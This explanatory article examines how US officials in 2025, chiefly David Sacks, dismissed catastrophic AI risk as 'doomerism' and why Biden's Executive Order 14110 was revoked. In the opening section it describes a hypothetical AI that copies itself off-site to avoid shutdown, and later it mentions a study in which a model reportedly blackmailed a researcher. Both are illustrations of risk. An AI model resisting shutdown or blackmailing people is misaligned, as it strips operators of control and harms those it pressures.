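# US federal officials' dismissal of catastrophic AI risk as "doomerism" in 2025

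## What the federal government did and said about AI risk in 2025

In 2025, the first year of Donald Trump's second term as president, the United States government changed its stance on the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). On the day he took office, Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, on the safe, secure and trustworthy development of AI, which his predecessor, Joe Biden, had signed in October 2023. Over the next eleven months, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, the Commerce Department dropped the word "safety" from the name of its AI testing institute, and David Sacks, Trump's chief adviser on AI, dismissed warnings of an AI catastrophe as the talk of "doomers". *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026), published by the news site Axios, describes the premise of the agenda Sacks helped to build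 as clearing away regulation, moving fast, and treating China as the main threat, ahead of catastrophic risk.

Officials still addressed some AI risks. The White House's July 2025 policy plan included work on AI-assisted weapons and on keeping AI systems under human control, and the renamed institute continued to test models.

### Catastrophic risk, misuse and loss of control

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that AI causes mass death or lasting, society-wide damage. Most AI harms in the daily news, such as biased hiring software or faked videos, fall outside the term unless they grow to that scale. The term does not imply any particular likelihood. Someone can think an AI catastrophe very improbable and still want the government to spend money on preventing one, much as people insure houses they do not expect to burn down.

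AI could lead to such a catastrophe in two main ways. One is misuse, in which people do great harm with a model that is working as designed. Suppose a man with a grudge and a year of college biology wants to make and release a dangerous virus. He can find papers on the subject, but his experiments keep failing, and he has no specialist to ask why. An AI model that could look at his results and tell him what went wrong would remove the obstacle that had been protecting everyone else.

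The other route is loss of control, in which AI systems act against their operators' intentions in ways the operators cannot stop or correct. This can happen even if nobody intends harm. Suppose a company puts an AI system in charge of its servers and tells it to keep a service running no matter what. When the engineers decide to shut the system down, it first copies itself onto computers outside the company, because a shutdown would interrupt the service. The engineers cannot find all the copies.

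The two can overlap (a criminal might release a system that he cannot call back), but they call for different precautions. Checking who orders synthetic DNA, for example, may stop a would-be poisoner but does nothing about a system that resists shutdown. An official can also take one route seriously and regard the other as science fiction, so it matters which one a given statement is about.

Most of the argument concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Unlike programs built for one job, such as playing chess, a single frontier model can write software, summarize a contract and answer questions about chemistry. The frontier moves quickly, and a model that led the field in 2023 was well behind by 2025. American companies building frontier models in 2025 included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI.

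### The officials

Trump took office on 20 January 2025 and signed all of that year's executive orders. Vance, a former investor and senator from Ohio, became Vice President the same day. He still held the office in October 2026, when *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) listed him as a member of a new White House task force on AI.

Sacks made most of the "doomer" remarks. He is a Silicon Valley investor, a partner at Craft Ventures and a co-host of *All-In*, a popular podcast about technology, business and politics. He hosted a fundraiser for Trump's campaign at his San Francisco home, according to Fortune's *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* (2024). Trump named him AI and crypto czar in December 2024, before the inauguration. "Czar" is Washington slang for someone who coordinates one subject across many agencies, and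 his formal title was Special Advisor for AI and Crypto.

He held that title as a special government employee, a category of temporary staff who may work no more than 130 days in any 365. In a letter questioning his status, the Office of Senator Warren (2025) pointed out that such employees face looser ethics rules than regular staff because their service is supposed to be short. Only days on which they are paid or do more than trivial work count towards the limit, which is how the job could last as long as it did. If every day since the inauguration had counted, Sacks would have reached the limit by the end of May 2025.

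Sacks left the czar job in March 2026. On the 26th he told Bloomberg Television that his time as a special government employee had ended, as Bose reported for Reuters, and an administration official confirmed his departure to Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*. A senior White House adviser had just said that Sacks would keep his czar duties while taking on a second role, according to Fox Business' *Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*, but he kept only the second role, as co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts and executives. This is why Ma (2026), in *Former AI czar calls Sanders' proposal for government equity a 'stupidity tax'*, calls him the former czar in June 2026, while CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, from that September, still describes him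 as a top Trump adviser on AI. He held the White House job when he made all of his 2025 posts and statements.

Trump eventually named Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence, AI czar on 4 October 2026, according to NPR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026).

Michael Kratsios, who had the more conventional post, directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The Senate confirmed him on 25 March 2025. During Trump's first term he was the government's chief technology officer and, for a time, acting head of research and engineering at the Pentagon. His office led the drafting of the July 2025 plan, according to the House Science, Space, and Technology Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a briefing paper for a hearing at which Kratsios was the only witness. He was still Trump's science and technology adviser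 in March 2026, when Sacks joined him as co-chair of the advisory council.

Sriram Krishnan was Senior Policy Advisor for Artificial Intelligence. He had worked at Facebook, Twitter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and he advised Elon Musk on remaking Twitter after Musk bought it. Trump announced his appointment in December 2024, according to NTD's *Former Musk Adviser Sriram Krishnan Leaving White House AI Role*. In June 2026 Krishnan announced that he would leave at the end of the month, and the Jerusalem Post reported that he gave no reason.

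Howard Lutnick, previously chief executive of the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald, runs the Commerce Department, which houses the federal AI testing institute. The Senate confirmed him by 51 votes to 45 on 18 February 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Howard Lutnick, Cantor CEO, Confirmed by Senate to Lead Commerce*, 2025), a week after Vance's speech in Paris. He was still in office in December 2026, when the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) announced that he would testify before a Senate committee on the 17th.

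### Timeline

| Date in 2025 | What happened | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | Trump revokes Executive Order 14110 | Legal text |
| 23 January | Trump signs Executive Order 14179, which calls for an AI action plan | Legal text |
| 11 February | Vance addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris | Prepared speech |
| June | Lutnick renames the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | Department statement |
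| 23 July | The White House publishes "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan" | Policy plan |
| August | Sacks writes on X that the "Doomer narratives were wrong" | Social media post |
| Autumn | Sacks attacks the funders of AI safety work and the AI company Anthropic | Social media posts and podcast |
| December | Trump signs an order aimed at state AI laws | Legal text |

The first two rows are easy to confuse because both orders concern the same Biden policy. Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025), where it is the 59th of 78 items on a list of cancelled actions. The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), issued three days later, refers to "the revoked Executive Order 14110", and in it Trump told agencies to look for remaining measures that stood in the way of his own policy. A letter he sent to the Speaker of the House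 that March, which Congress printed with the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), confirms the sequence.

In Executive Order 14179, Trump also gave three officials 180 days to submit the plan, which made it due on 22 July. The White House unveiled it the next day, along with three further orders on exports of American AI, permits for data centers, and what the administration called "woke AI" in government purchasing.

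The December order came from a less publicly visible part of the White House. Krishnan was instrumental in writing it, according to The American Conservative's *Senior AI Advisor to Leave Trump Administration*.

### How much weight each kind of source carries

These items differ a good deal in how much authority stands behind them and how much care went into the wording.

Executive orders rank highest. The president signs them, the government publishes them in the Federal Register, and agencies have to act on them so far as the law allows. Someone has normally checked each phrase for its legal effect. They are weaker than statutes, since Congress does not vote on them and a later president can cancel them, as happened to Biden's AI order. They are also a poor source on a president's reasons, because their opening paragraphs state a purpose in general terms and the rest is instructions.

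The Action Plan is the fullest statement of what the administration as a whole wanted, because it passed through several offices and the White House drew on more than 10,000 public comments in preparing it. But it consists of recommendations, which don't prove that agencies acted on them or that anyone funded them.

Lutnick's June statement is harder to classify. It is authoritative about the administrative change it announced, which he had the power to make, but the language around that change is that of a press release, meant to persuade. The White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), for instance, is a page of compliments from the technology industry, issued the day after the plan came out. It is good evidence of who supported the plan, but not of whether the critics had a point.

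Vance's Paris speech has no legal force, but it is fair to hold him to its wording because he gave it from a prepared text, as Vice President, to an audience of foreign leaders. It would be a mistake, though, to read a considered position into an aside from a speech like Trump's on the Action Plan. In Rev's transcript, *Trump AI Action Plan*, he moves within a few sentences from foreign investment to the bombing of Iran and then to thanking "White House AI Czar, David Sacks" for organizing the event.

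Social media posts and podcasts are the least carefully worded of these sources, and neither commits the government to anything. An official can write and publish a post on X in a minute, with no lawyer or colleague reading it first, and the format rewards a sharp phrase over a qualified one. Podcast talk is even looser, but it gives speakers room to explain themselves, and an hour of conversation sometimes includes the argument that a post only hints at. When Sacks wrote that the doomers were wrong, he was giving his own view, and it would take further evidence to show that the administration had adopted it.

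These remarks matter because Sacks was one of the three officials Trump made responsible for the Action Plan in Executive Order 14179, which lists him by his formal title. He posted about doomers within weeks of the plan's release.

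## What officials meant by "doomer"

In the 2000s, people on internet forums about peak oil (the idea that world oil production would soon begin to decline permanently) used "doomer" for members who expected industrial society to collapse. Around 2018 the word became a meme, a cartoon of a gloomy, chain-smoking man in his twenties who has given up on the future. People arguing about AI also adopted the word, and its use spread after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022 and many more people began to wonder whether machines could escape human control.

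Opponents of the "doomers" called themselves techno-optimists and accelerationists. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*, describes these as two camps in Silicon Valley and puts the investor Marc Andreessen close to the center of both. Accelerationists want companies to build AI as fast as they can. To them, a doomer could be anyone who wanted to go slower, as well as someone who thought AI would probably kill everyone. Sacks, who comes from the same investing world, used the word at least as loosely.

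### The senses of the word

It is hard to document Sacks using "doomer" in the strict sense of someone who thinks human extinction is likely. He came closest on a podcast that Andreessen's firm posted on 3 November 2025, according to a16z's *David Sacks* (2025). A host asked about his recent suggestion that climate doomerism was giving way to AI doomerism. Sacks responded by talking about effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to calculate how to do the most good, according to the transcript of a rebroadcast in StationLM's *Replay 2025* (2026). He said they had taken up existential risk on the reasoning that "if there's like a 1% chance of AI ending the world", everyone should drop everything else and work on that. The people he described think extinction is very unlikely but want to act on the risk anyway, so they are not doomers in the strict sense.

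*Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025) quotes the August post in which Sacks wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He was rejecting the prediction of a takeoff, in which one AI system rapidly improves itself and leaves everyone else behind. Someone could expect a takeoff and still think it would end well, so this line, his best known, doesn't settle what he meant by "doomer".

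"Doomer" also came to cover people who forecast mass unemployment. In June 2025 Sacks spoke at an Amazon Web Services summit in Washington, days after Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Struyk reported Sacks's reply for CNN in *Trump AI czar hits back at ‘doomer cult’ and mass-unemployment fears*: "I don't think we're going to have 20% unemployment." Sacks reasoned that AI can replace parts of a job more easily than a whole one. He thought AI might raise economic growth to 4 or 5%, but conceded that some students and workers would need retraining.

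Struyk's report presents overestimating job losses as one mark of what Sacks called the "doomer cult". The direct quotations link the two less closely, but Sacks made the connection himself two months later, in the August post, when he wrote that "apocalyptic predictions of job loss are as overhyped as AGI itself". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the mental work people do.) An economist could accept Amodei's forecast in full without having any view about human extinction.

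As Sacks used the word at the Amazon summit, a doomer is someone who wants AI regulated. He told the audience that the "doomer cult, or mentality, or whatever you want to call it" had captured many minds, and he cited as an example the 1,000 bills then moving through state legislatures, CIO Dive reported. He urged the technology executives in the room to organize and speak out for their industry.

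A count of AI bills is poor evidence of doomerism, though. Congress was then considering a ten-year freeze on enforcing state AI laws, and Struyk noted that it would have covered laws against hiring discrimination and explicit deepfakes. A legislator can support such laws without believing that AI threatens civilization. The state laws Sacks criticized at greatest length on the November podcast also dealt with discrimination by algorithms.

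Finally, "doomer" could mean a member of a funded network, which Sacks called the "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Fortune, November 2025). Membership depends on a person's money and associates, and only indirectly on their beliefs about AI.

### Who used the word

All of these uses come from Sacks. The word "doomer" does not appear in Executive Order 14179, the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), or Vance's Paris speech (Roll Call, *Remarks*, 2025).

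Kratsios preferred to talk about fear. In April 2025, in his first public remarks after the Senate confirmed him, he accused the Biden administration of leading with a "spirit of fear" (Mathews, 2025, *Trump’s tech and science policy chief*). The complaint was part of a broader argument about national decline. In the prepared text, he said that over several decades America had become complacent, "forgetting old dreams of building a wondrous future" (Kratsios, 2025, *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the Endless Frontiers Retreat*). He has also complained that international efforts to govern AI "maintain a general atmosphere of fear", a remark Platformer quoted in May 2026 in *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

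Kratsios was criticizing the mood of governments, whereas "doomer" is a label for a person. He didn't say in either of his phrases whether the thing people fear is real. It would be unfair to attribute Sacks's vocabulary to him or to Krishnan.

Journalists have also linked the word "doomer" to officials more closely than the quotations justify. *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'* (Bove, 2026) quotes Sacks as saying "self-inflicted injury" and "fit of pessimism" at Davos in January 2026, but the phrase "AI doomer mindset" in the article is Bove's.

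### Four ways to set a warning aside

Officials in 2025 could dismiss warnings of catastrophic AI risk without calling anyone a doomer. They denied the danger, ranked it below other aims, discredited the people who warned of it, and emphasized a different danger instead. Some of these responses depend more on evidence about AI than others.

On the November podcast, Sacks denied that "the AI" comes up "with its own objective" and added that he had seen no evidence of a change. His claim is useful because researchers can test whether it is false by giving a model a task and watching whether it pursues goals that nobody set.

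Even if the claim is true, it rules out fewer risks than it seems to. A server system that copies itself to escape a shutdown is still pursuing the objective its owners gave it, and when a criminal misuses AI, the objective comes from the criminal.

In Paris, Vance ranked AI safety below other aims. GZERO Media's *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (2025) reports that he told the summit, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," and then said his subject was AI opportunity. This is a statement of priorities, which no experiment could refute and which is compatible with believing the danger is real. Hodges (2025), in an approving opinion piece, *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda*, quotes Vance's assurance that not all safety concerns "go out the window". A ranking does rest on evidence when the speaker defends it by saying what would be lost through caution,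 because others can check that claim.

On the podcast, Sacks attributed a political motive to warnings about AI. He argued that "the left needs a central organizing catastrophe" to justify taking over the economy and controlling information. He said climate change no longer frightened people because the predicted floods had not arrived, so AI was taking its place. He added that even some Republican politicians were falling for it.

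The claim that people who warn of catastrophic AI risk have an interest in doing so can also be tested against evidence, but it is about those people. It could be entirely correct without changing the size of the risk. Checking whether their warnings are right requires evidence about the risk itself.

Sacks made a better argument in the same answer when he criticized the methods of safety research. He called many safety studies "contrived", mentioned one in which an AI model supposedly blackmailed a researcher, and said that it is "very easy to steer the model towards the answer that you want". Other researchers could test this criticism by rerunning an experiment without the leading instructions and seeing whether the behavior persists. But Sacks did not say which instructions had steered the model in the blackmail study.

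### "Not the Terminator"

The replacement argument took up more of the podcast. Sacks thought the biggest risk of AI was one that George Orwell had described. "It's not the Terminator," he said. "It's 1984." He feared "Orwellian AI", which lies to people and rewrites history to suit whoever is in power.

Sacks based his argument on rules against algorithmic discrimination, which Colorado, Illinois and California had each adopted in some form. He said that under such a rule, a developer can be liable if a model's output has a disparate impact on a protected group, meaning it leaves members of that group worse off than others, even if the output is accurate and the developer intended no harm. Because a developer cannot foresee every way customers will use a model, the only way Sacks could see to comply was to build in a layer that withholds or distorts answers that might have such an effect.

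He thought this had already begun. He said the Biden order contained "something like 20 pages" of language on diversity, equity and inclusion, and that the first version of Google's Gemini model had depicted George Washington as Black. He argued that as AI becomes the main way people get information, whoever controls it controls what the public sees. He added that the same systems would be useful for surveillance, because a personal AI assistant learns nearly everything about its owner.

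Some of this is persuasive. The Gemini pictures showed that a developer's choices can make a model misrepresent history to millions of users at once. Governments have long censored and surveilled people, so the forecast doesn't depend on speculative technology. The worry also extends beyond Sacks's side of politics. Platformer reported that when the Trump administration began considering government reviews of new models in 2026, critics feared it would block models whose answers it considered "woke".

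The argument is weaker on cause. Sacks connected the Gemini pictures to the Biden order only by saying that "those distorted outputs came from somewhere". Google could have made the mistake without any prompting from Washington. Researchers could compare a model's answers before and after a discrimination law takes effect to see whether such laws push developers to distort them, but Sacks cited no such comparison.

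He also called the Orwellian danger "by far the biggest risk of AI", but he gave no estimate of the other risks, which he would need to support that ranking. Both dangers could be real. A government could use AI to spy on its citizens while a terrorist uses it to design a virus.

He presented them as rivals because, in his view, rules justified by appeals to catastrophe give the government the tools of control he fears. Whether he is right depends on the rule. Requiring federal approval before any model is released would give officials much more leverage over what models say about politics than requiring tests of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen.

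### People the label fits badly

Amodei is hard to classify because he both warns about AI and builds it. "I get very angry when people call me a doomer," he said in a July 2025 interview on the *Big Technology* podcast, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025). He said he wanted the benefits of AI quickly because his father died in 2006 of a disease whose cure rate rose from 50% to roughly 95% within the next three or four years. He said he was warning about the risks "so that we don't have to slow down".

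He did say he would call for slowing down a lot if models advanced by a few years while the techniques for steering them did not improve, but he saw no evidence that the technology was uncontrollable. So he is not a doomer in the strict sense, although he is one if the word means someone who predicts heavy job losses or wants regulation. In the same interview, he said that some US officials were upset with him for opposing the freeze on state AI laws, supporting controls on chip exports to China and talking about AI's economic effects, none of which requires believing that extinction is likely.

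Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computing, for his work on deep learning, the method behind today's models. He is a doomer in the loose sense because he signed a 2023 open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for six months, and has supported regulation since. But he treats catastrophe as a serious possibility rather than a certainty, and he does not run a frontier AI company that strict rules might protect from competitors.

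Suppose a woman with no public profile thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause a disaster that kills a million Americans, and a 95% chance that no such disaster will happen. She still wants the government to test frontier models before companies release them, because a 5% chance of a million deaths is an expected loss of 50,000 lives. If testing removed a tenth of the danger, it would save 5,000 lives on average, and she can compare that figure with the cost of the tests.

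Sacks's complaint about expected value is stronger against an extreme version of this reasoning. If someone treats the end of humanity as infinitely bad, even a one-in-a-billion chance of it outweighs every ordinary concern and can justify almost any policy. The woman who wants testing uses finite numbers, so someone who thinks 5% is far too high can put in a lower figure and see whether testing is still worth the money.

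Sacks himself is the last hard case. He warned of a state that used AI to watch everyone and falsify the past, which would itself be an AI catastrophe. He projected a few early signs forward and asked the country to act before it was too late, which is roughly what he accused doomers of doing. He also had not always dismissed the danger of AGI itself. In 2024, before he joined the government, he called AGI "a potential successor species" and found it unsettling that OpenAI had made building it an explicit mission.

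### Whether the label is fair

The word "doomer" does describe a real group of people. In September 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two longtime researchers on AI risk, published a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they meant the title literally. People who hold this view mainly assume that AI will far surpass human abilities and that nobody knows how to control it when it does. A short name for them is convenient, as "hawk" is in arguments about war. Even Amodei uses the word. In the July interview he said "There are doomers out there" and called their arguments that nobody can build the technology safely "gobbledygook."

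Sacks also makes a fair point about accountability in his comparison with climate change. Forecasters who keep predicting disasters should lose credibility when the disasters don't happen, and a name for the group helps the public track its record.

The label "doomer" makes it harder to check predictions against outcomes because it obscures who predicted what. It groups together people who disagree about how probable a catastrophe is, when it might come and what to do about it. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international halt to the development of more powerful AI, whereas Amodei wants companies to disclose more about their models' risks as they continue building them. If entry-level office jobs are still plentiful in 2030, Amodei's employment forecast will have failed, but that won't be evidence about whether a model can help someone make a pathogen. Anyone who treats both predictions as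 "doomer narratives" will be tempted to count the failed jobs forecast against the pathogen warning.

In its broadest sense, the term eventually applied to members of the administration. By May 2026, the administration was discussing a formal government review of new AI models, after national security officials became worried about how well Anthropic's Mythos model could find ways to break into software. Platformer observed that what Sacks had dismissed as the doomer industrial complex now included a growing number of federal agencies and Trump officials.

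## Safety rules as a burden: the revocation of Executive Order 14110

By the time Sacks, as an official, was publicly attacking doomers, Trump had already revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110, the main federal policy on AI safety. Trump and his party had called the order a burden on innovation. That argument doesn't require AI to be harmless, since a rule can address a real danger and still do more harm than good. Whether this order did depends on what Biden had asked companies to do.

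### What Biden's order required

*Executive Order 14110* (White House, 2023) based its provisions on catastrophe on the term "dual-use foundation model", which it defined as a large general-purpose model that is good at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health, or that someone could easily modify to be good at them. Its three examples covered both misuse and loss of control: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software flaws automatically; and evading human control through deception.

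Companies developing these models had to report any current or planned training to the Commerce Department, along with how they protected it from attack. They had to disclose who held the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which a thief could use to run the model) and how they protected those weights. They also had to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get a model to do something harmful. Until the government issued guidance on testing, companies had to share only the results of tests they had already chosen to run, on subjects such as biological weapons, hacking and whether a model could copy itself.

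Biden's order used computing power to decide who had to report. The duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or steps of arithmetic. For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23, because a much smaller model of that kind might help someone design a pathogen. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second also had to report the clusters' location and power. Running at its theoretical maximum, such a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to reach the 10^26 threshold.

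The order's reporting provisions required companies to tell the government what they were doing but gave officials no power to stop them. Companies did not need permission to train or release a model.

Biden also told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring cloud computing companies to report foreign customers who trained large models on American machines. He ordered a study of how AI could increase biological risks, and a system for screening orders of synthetic DNA. The screening was voluntary for DNA suppliers, but researchers with federal life-science grants would have to buy from suppliers that took part.

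The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute under powers it already had, according to *Trump’s Week One Actions on AI, What’s Affected, and What Comes Next*, an explainer from the AI policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The institute therefore did not legally depend on the order, though it helped carry out the order's instructions on testing and standards. People often associate the two because the government announced the institute a day after the order.

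Other parts of the order had little to do with catastrophic risk. Biden wrote that workers should have a say in how employers adopt AI, including through collective bargaining, and that his administration would not tolerate AI that deepened discrimination in hiring, housing or healthcare. He also told agencies to make visas easier for AI specialists to get and to give researchers access to computing power. Someone could object to the civil rights language and want to keep the reports on biological weapons, or the reverse.

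### Which order revoked it

Executive Order 14148 revoked Executive Order 14110, as recorded in the notes to the federal statute on AI, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401*. Many accounts wrongly credit the revocation to Executive Order 14179, which came three days later.

The White House helped to spread the mistaken belief that the second order, Executive Order 14179, revoked the Biden order. Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), lists the revocation among the things that "today's executive order" does. The opening of the order is also misleading, because Trump wrote there that "this order revokes certain existing AI policies". The rest of the text only orders a review of leftover Biden measures, which agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind if they got in the way of American dominance in AI.

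Trump gave no reason specific to AI in the order of 20 January 2025 that revoked Executive Order 14110. According to the White House text, he introduced it with complaints about diversity programs, border policy and "climate extremism". His explanation for cancelling the AI order therefore has to come from other documents.

### The reasons Trump and his party gave

Trump had promised to revoke the order since at least December 2023, when he told a rally in Iowa that he would cancel it and ban the use of AI to censor Americans on his first day back in office, according to The Washington Times (2024). In the platform it adopted the following July, the Republican Party (2024) called the order a "dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation, and imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" and promised instead to support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing".

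The January fact sheet again used the word "dangerous" to describe the order rather than AI. It complained of "onerous and unnecessary government control" and of requirements that would stifle innovation and threaten American leadership, but it didn't identify any of those requirements or estimate any costs. Trump wrote in Executive Order 14179 of "barriers" to innovation and of AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". He did not say there whether AI poses catastrophic risks, such as helping someone make a pathogen, or whether those risks are too small to matter.

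These documents contain two objections. The complaint about ideology applies, at most, to the Biden order's provisions on discrimination and equity. It gives no reason to stop collecting the results of tests for biological weapons, and Trump could have cancelled the civil rights provisions alone. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025), an Associated Press report, points out that Biden's order did not restrict free speech.

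The complaint about burden applies to the safety reports. It rests on the claims that the order placed a large burden on AI companies, that this burden slowed innovation, and that any added safety was not worth the delay. Trump and the Republican Party asserted the first two claims and implied the third by calling the control "unnecessary".

### What compliance would have cost

In September 2024, before the presidential election, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have put the required reporting on a regular schedule. According to the proposal in the Federal Register (2024), between zero and 15 companies exceeded the reporting thresholds at the time, all of them "well-resourced technology companies". The bureau estimated that reporting would take all the companies together 5,000 hours a year.

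If 15 companies shared the work equally, each would spend about 333 hours a year on it, or a little over eight weeks of one employee's time. If only five companies had to report, each would spend 1,000 hours, about half a year of one person's work. Even at $300 an hour, a rate for lawyers and senior engineers, the work would cost the whole industry $1.5 million a year.

The bureau was estimating the burden of its own rule, and agencies have an incentive to make such burdens look small. Its figure also covers only the time spent on reporting. Companies would have had to notify the bureau every quarter of large training runs planned for the next six months, and answer its questions within 30 days. The bureau listed topics for those questions but could also ask about others. A company that had stopped doing anything reportable would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters. The law firm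 Mayer Brown (2024) warned clients that failing to report could bring a fine of up to $10,000 or up to a year in prison.

A count of hours also leaves out the risk to companies' secrets. The reports would have told the government what each company planned to train and how it guarded its most valuable property. The bureau called this information "extremely sensitive" and promised to keep it confidential, but a leak could have cost a company far more than the paperwork.

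Still, quarterly reporting never began. The Biden administration left office without finalizing the rule, as Americans for Responsible Innovation noted. Companies instead faced a mandatory survey, which the bureau sent on 26 January 2024 to those it had identified as building or planning to build the largest models. They were required to share information until Trump ended the requirement, but little is publicly known about how those exchanges worked, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

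The other parts of the order also had costs. The cloud computing rule might have been expensive for the companies it covered, but it never became final either. The reporting duty did not impose large costs, and neither the fact sheet nor the platform identifies any elsewhere in the order. Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the AI company Scale and a supporter of the new administration, told the Associated Press that the order was too long but declined to name anything harmful in it. He said there were parts "that we strongly agree with".

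### Whether the order slowed innovation

A small cost can still slow an industry if it comes at a bad time or scares off investors. But the American AI industry that people praised in early 2025 had operated under Biden's order for almost 15 months.

In Paris, Vance credited the American lead in AI to an open regulatory environment. The European Conservative's *JD Vance Chides von der Leyen for Censorship and Overregulation* reports that he presented the American approach as a model for other countries. He spoke three weeks after the revocation, too soon for it to have produced that lead. Vance could answer that the lead predated Biden's order and that the order would have eroded it in time. He could also answer that the regulatory environment stayed open because the order required so little, but that would mean the order wasn't much of a burden.

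Trump supplied similar evidence the day after the revocation, when he promoted Stargate, a joint venture between OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to invest up to $500 billion in data centers and the electricity to run them. Planning a project of that size takes more than a day, so the companies must have done much of it while Biden's order was in force. They may have expected Trump to cancel the order, since he had promised to, but it had not stopped them from preparing to build.

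The industry might still have grown faster without the order. Officials could have shown this by citing a company that postponed a training run, kept a model just below the threshold to avoid reporting, or moved work abroad. The January documents contain no such case.

Another argument is that the order helped the industry. Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office under Biden, told the Associated Press that Americans are among the least trusting of AI in the developed world, and that addressing their concerns matters if they are to adopt what businesses are building. But she didn't show that a confidential report to the Commerce Department would make anyone trust AI more, and most people never heard of the reporting duty.

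### The case that light rules grow

The better argument against the order is that it might have led to more burdensome rules. The investor Marc Andreessen worried in the summer of 2024 that America would "deliberately hamstring ourselves through onerous regulations" while China moved ahead. A company deciding whether to spend billions on a data center has to guess what the rules will be five years later, and an early rule is evidence about later ones.

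Biden's order gives this worry some support, since he evidently regarded reporting as a start. He told the Department of Homeland Security to recommend ways of "regulating or overseeing the training, deployment, publication, or use" of models that might help make weapons. He told other officials to work towards making AI safety guidelines mandatory for operators of critical infrastructure.

The thresholds could also have caught more companies as computing became cheaper. In 2024, the 10^26 figure was higher than the computing power behind "all or virtually all models in use", according to the Federal Register notice. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected the number of companies above it to rise over the next few years. It also said that the Commerce Secretary would update the thresholds, which might limit the increase, but a future secretary could have lowered them instead. In *Comments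 to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (2024), Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, objected to the reliance on computing thresholds. Computing power is at best a rough guide to danger, since a company might use a great deal of it to train a harmless model or, with better methods, much less to train a dangerous one.

How far this justifies revoking the order depends on whether the government could have stopped the growth another way. Trump controlled the Commerce Department from his first day, so he could have kept the reports, raised the threshold and told his officials to propose nothing further. That would have reassured investors while he was in office, though not about his successor, whom revocation can't bind either.

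### The dispute over legal authority

Some critics objected to Biden's use of the Defense Production Act to create the reporting duty. The act, a Korean War law, lets presidents make sure American industry can supply the country's defense. It also allows the government to demand information from companies to study the industrial base's capabilities.

The Commerce Department argued that AI fits this purpose because makers of aircraft, missile launchers and cybersecurity software already use AI models, so the military needs to know whether the best models will be available, reliable and safe from sabotage. It justified asking for the results of safety tests by saying that the government must prepare for enemies who use the same models to develop weapons.

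The department's case is plausible because the law's wording gives the president broad power to collect information. But it fits Biden's purpose less well. He wrote the order to govern the safety of a civilian technology, and whether a chatbot can copy itself is not closely related to whether the country can build enough missiles. Some Republicans in Congress called the order a flawed use of the law, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. Adam Thierer, a technology policy scholar at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected more broadly. "The White House should not have tried to make AI laws by executive decree," he said in the institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*.

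Thierer's objection to a president acting alone would hold even if the reports were cheap to produce and the danger were real. The natural remedy would be to ask Congress for a law requiring the same reports, but Trump did not ask for one when he revoked the order.

### Whether the safety was worth the price

Anyone who says the safety gain didn't justify the burden has to estimate the gain. Trump's two January orders, the fact sheet and the platform contain no such estimate. None of the four discusses biological weapons, hacking or loss of control in connection with AI.

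Defenders of Biden's order can't show a large gain either. The reports were confidential, so the public has no list of dangers they revealed. Reporting also doesn't prevent harm by itself. If a company had told the Commerce Department that its new model could guide a novice through making a virus, officials would have needed some other power, or the company's cooperation, to do anything about it. The reports would have helped by warning officials in time to alert hospitals, secure laboratories or ask Congress to act.

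The answer depends heavily on the size of the cost, as a rough calculation shows. If the government values preventing one death at $10 million, roughly the figure federal agencies use, a disaster that killed a million Americans would be a loss of $10 trillion. Reporting that cost $1.5 million a year would then pay for itself if it lowered the yearly chance of such a disaster by about one in seven million. Even someone who thinks the disaster very unlikely might accept that.

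If Andreessen was right, and the fear of further regulation cost the country $1 billion a year in lost innovation, reporting would have to lower the yearly chance of catastrophe by one in 10,000 to justify that cost. If the total risk is one in 10,000 a year, reporting would have to eliminate it, which reports alone could not do. The disagreement is therefore mostly about the indirect cost and the size of the risk, and Trump offered no figure for either.

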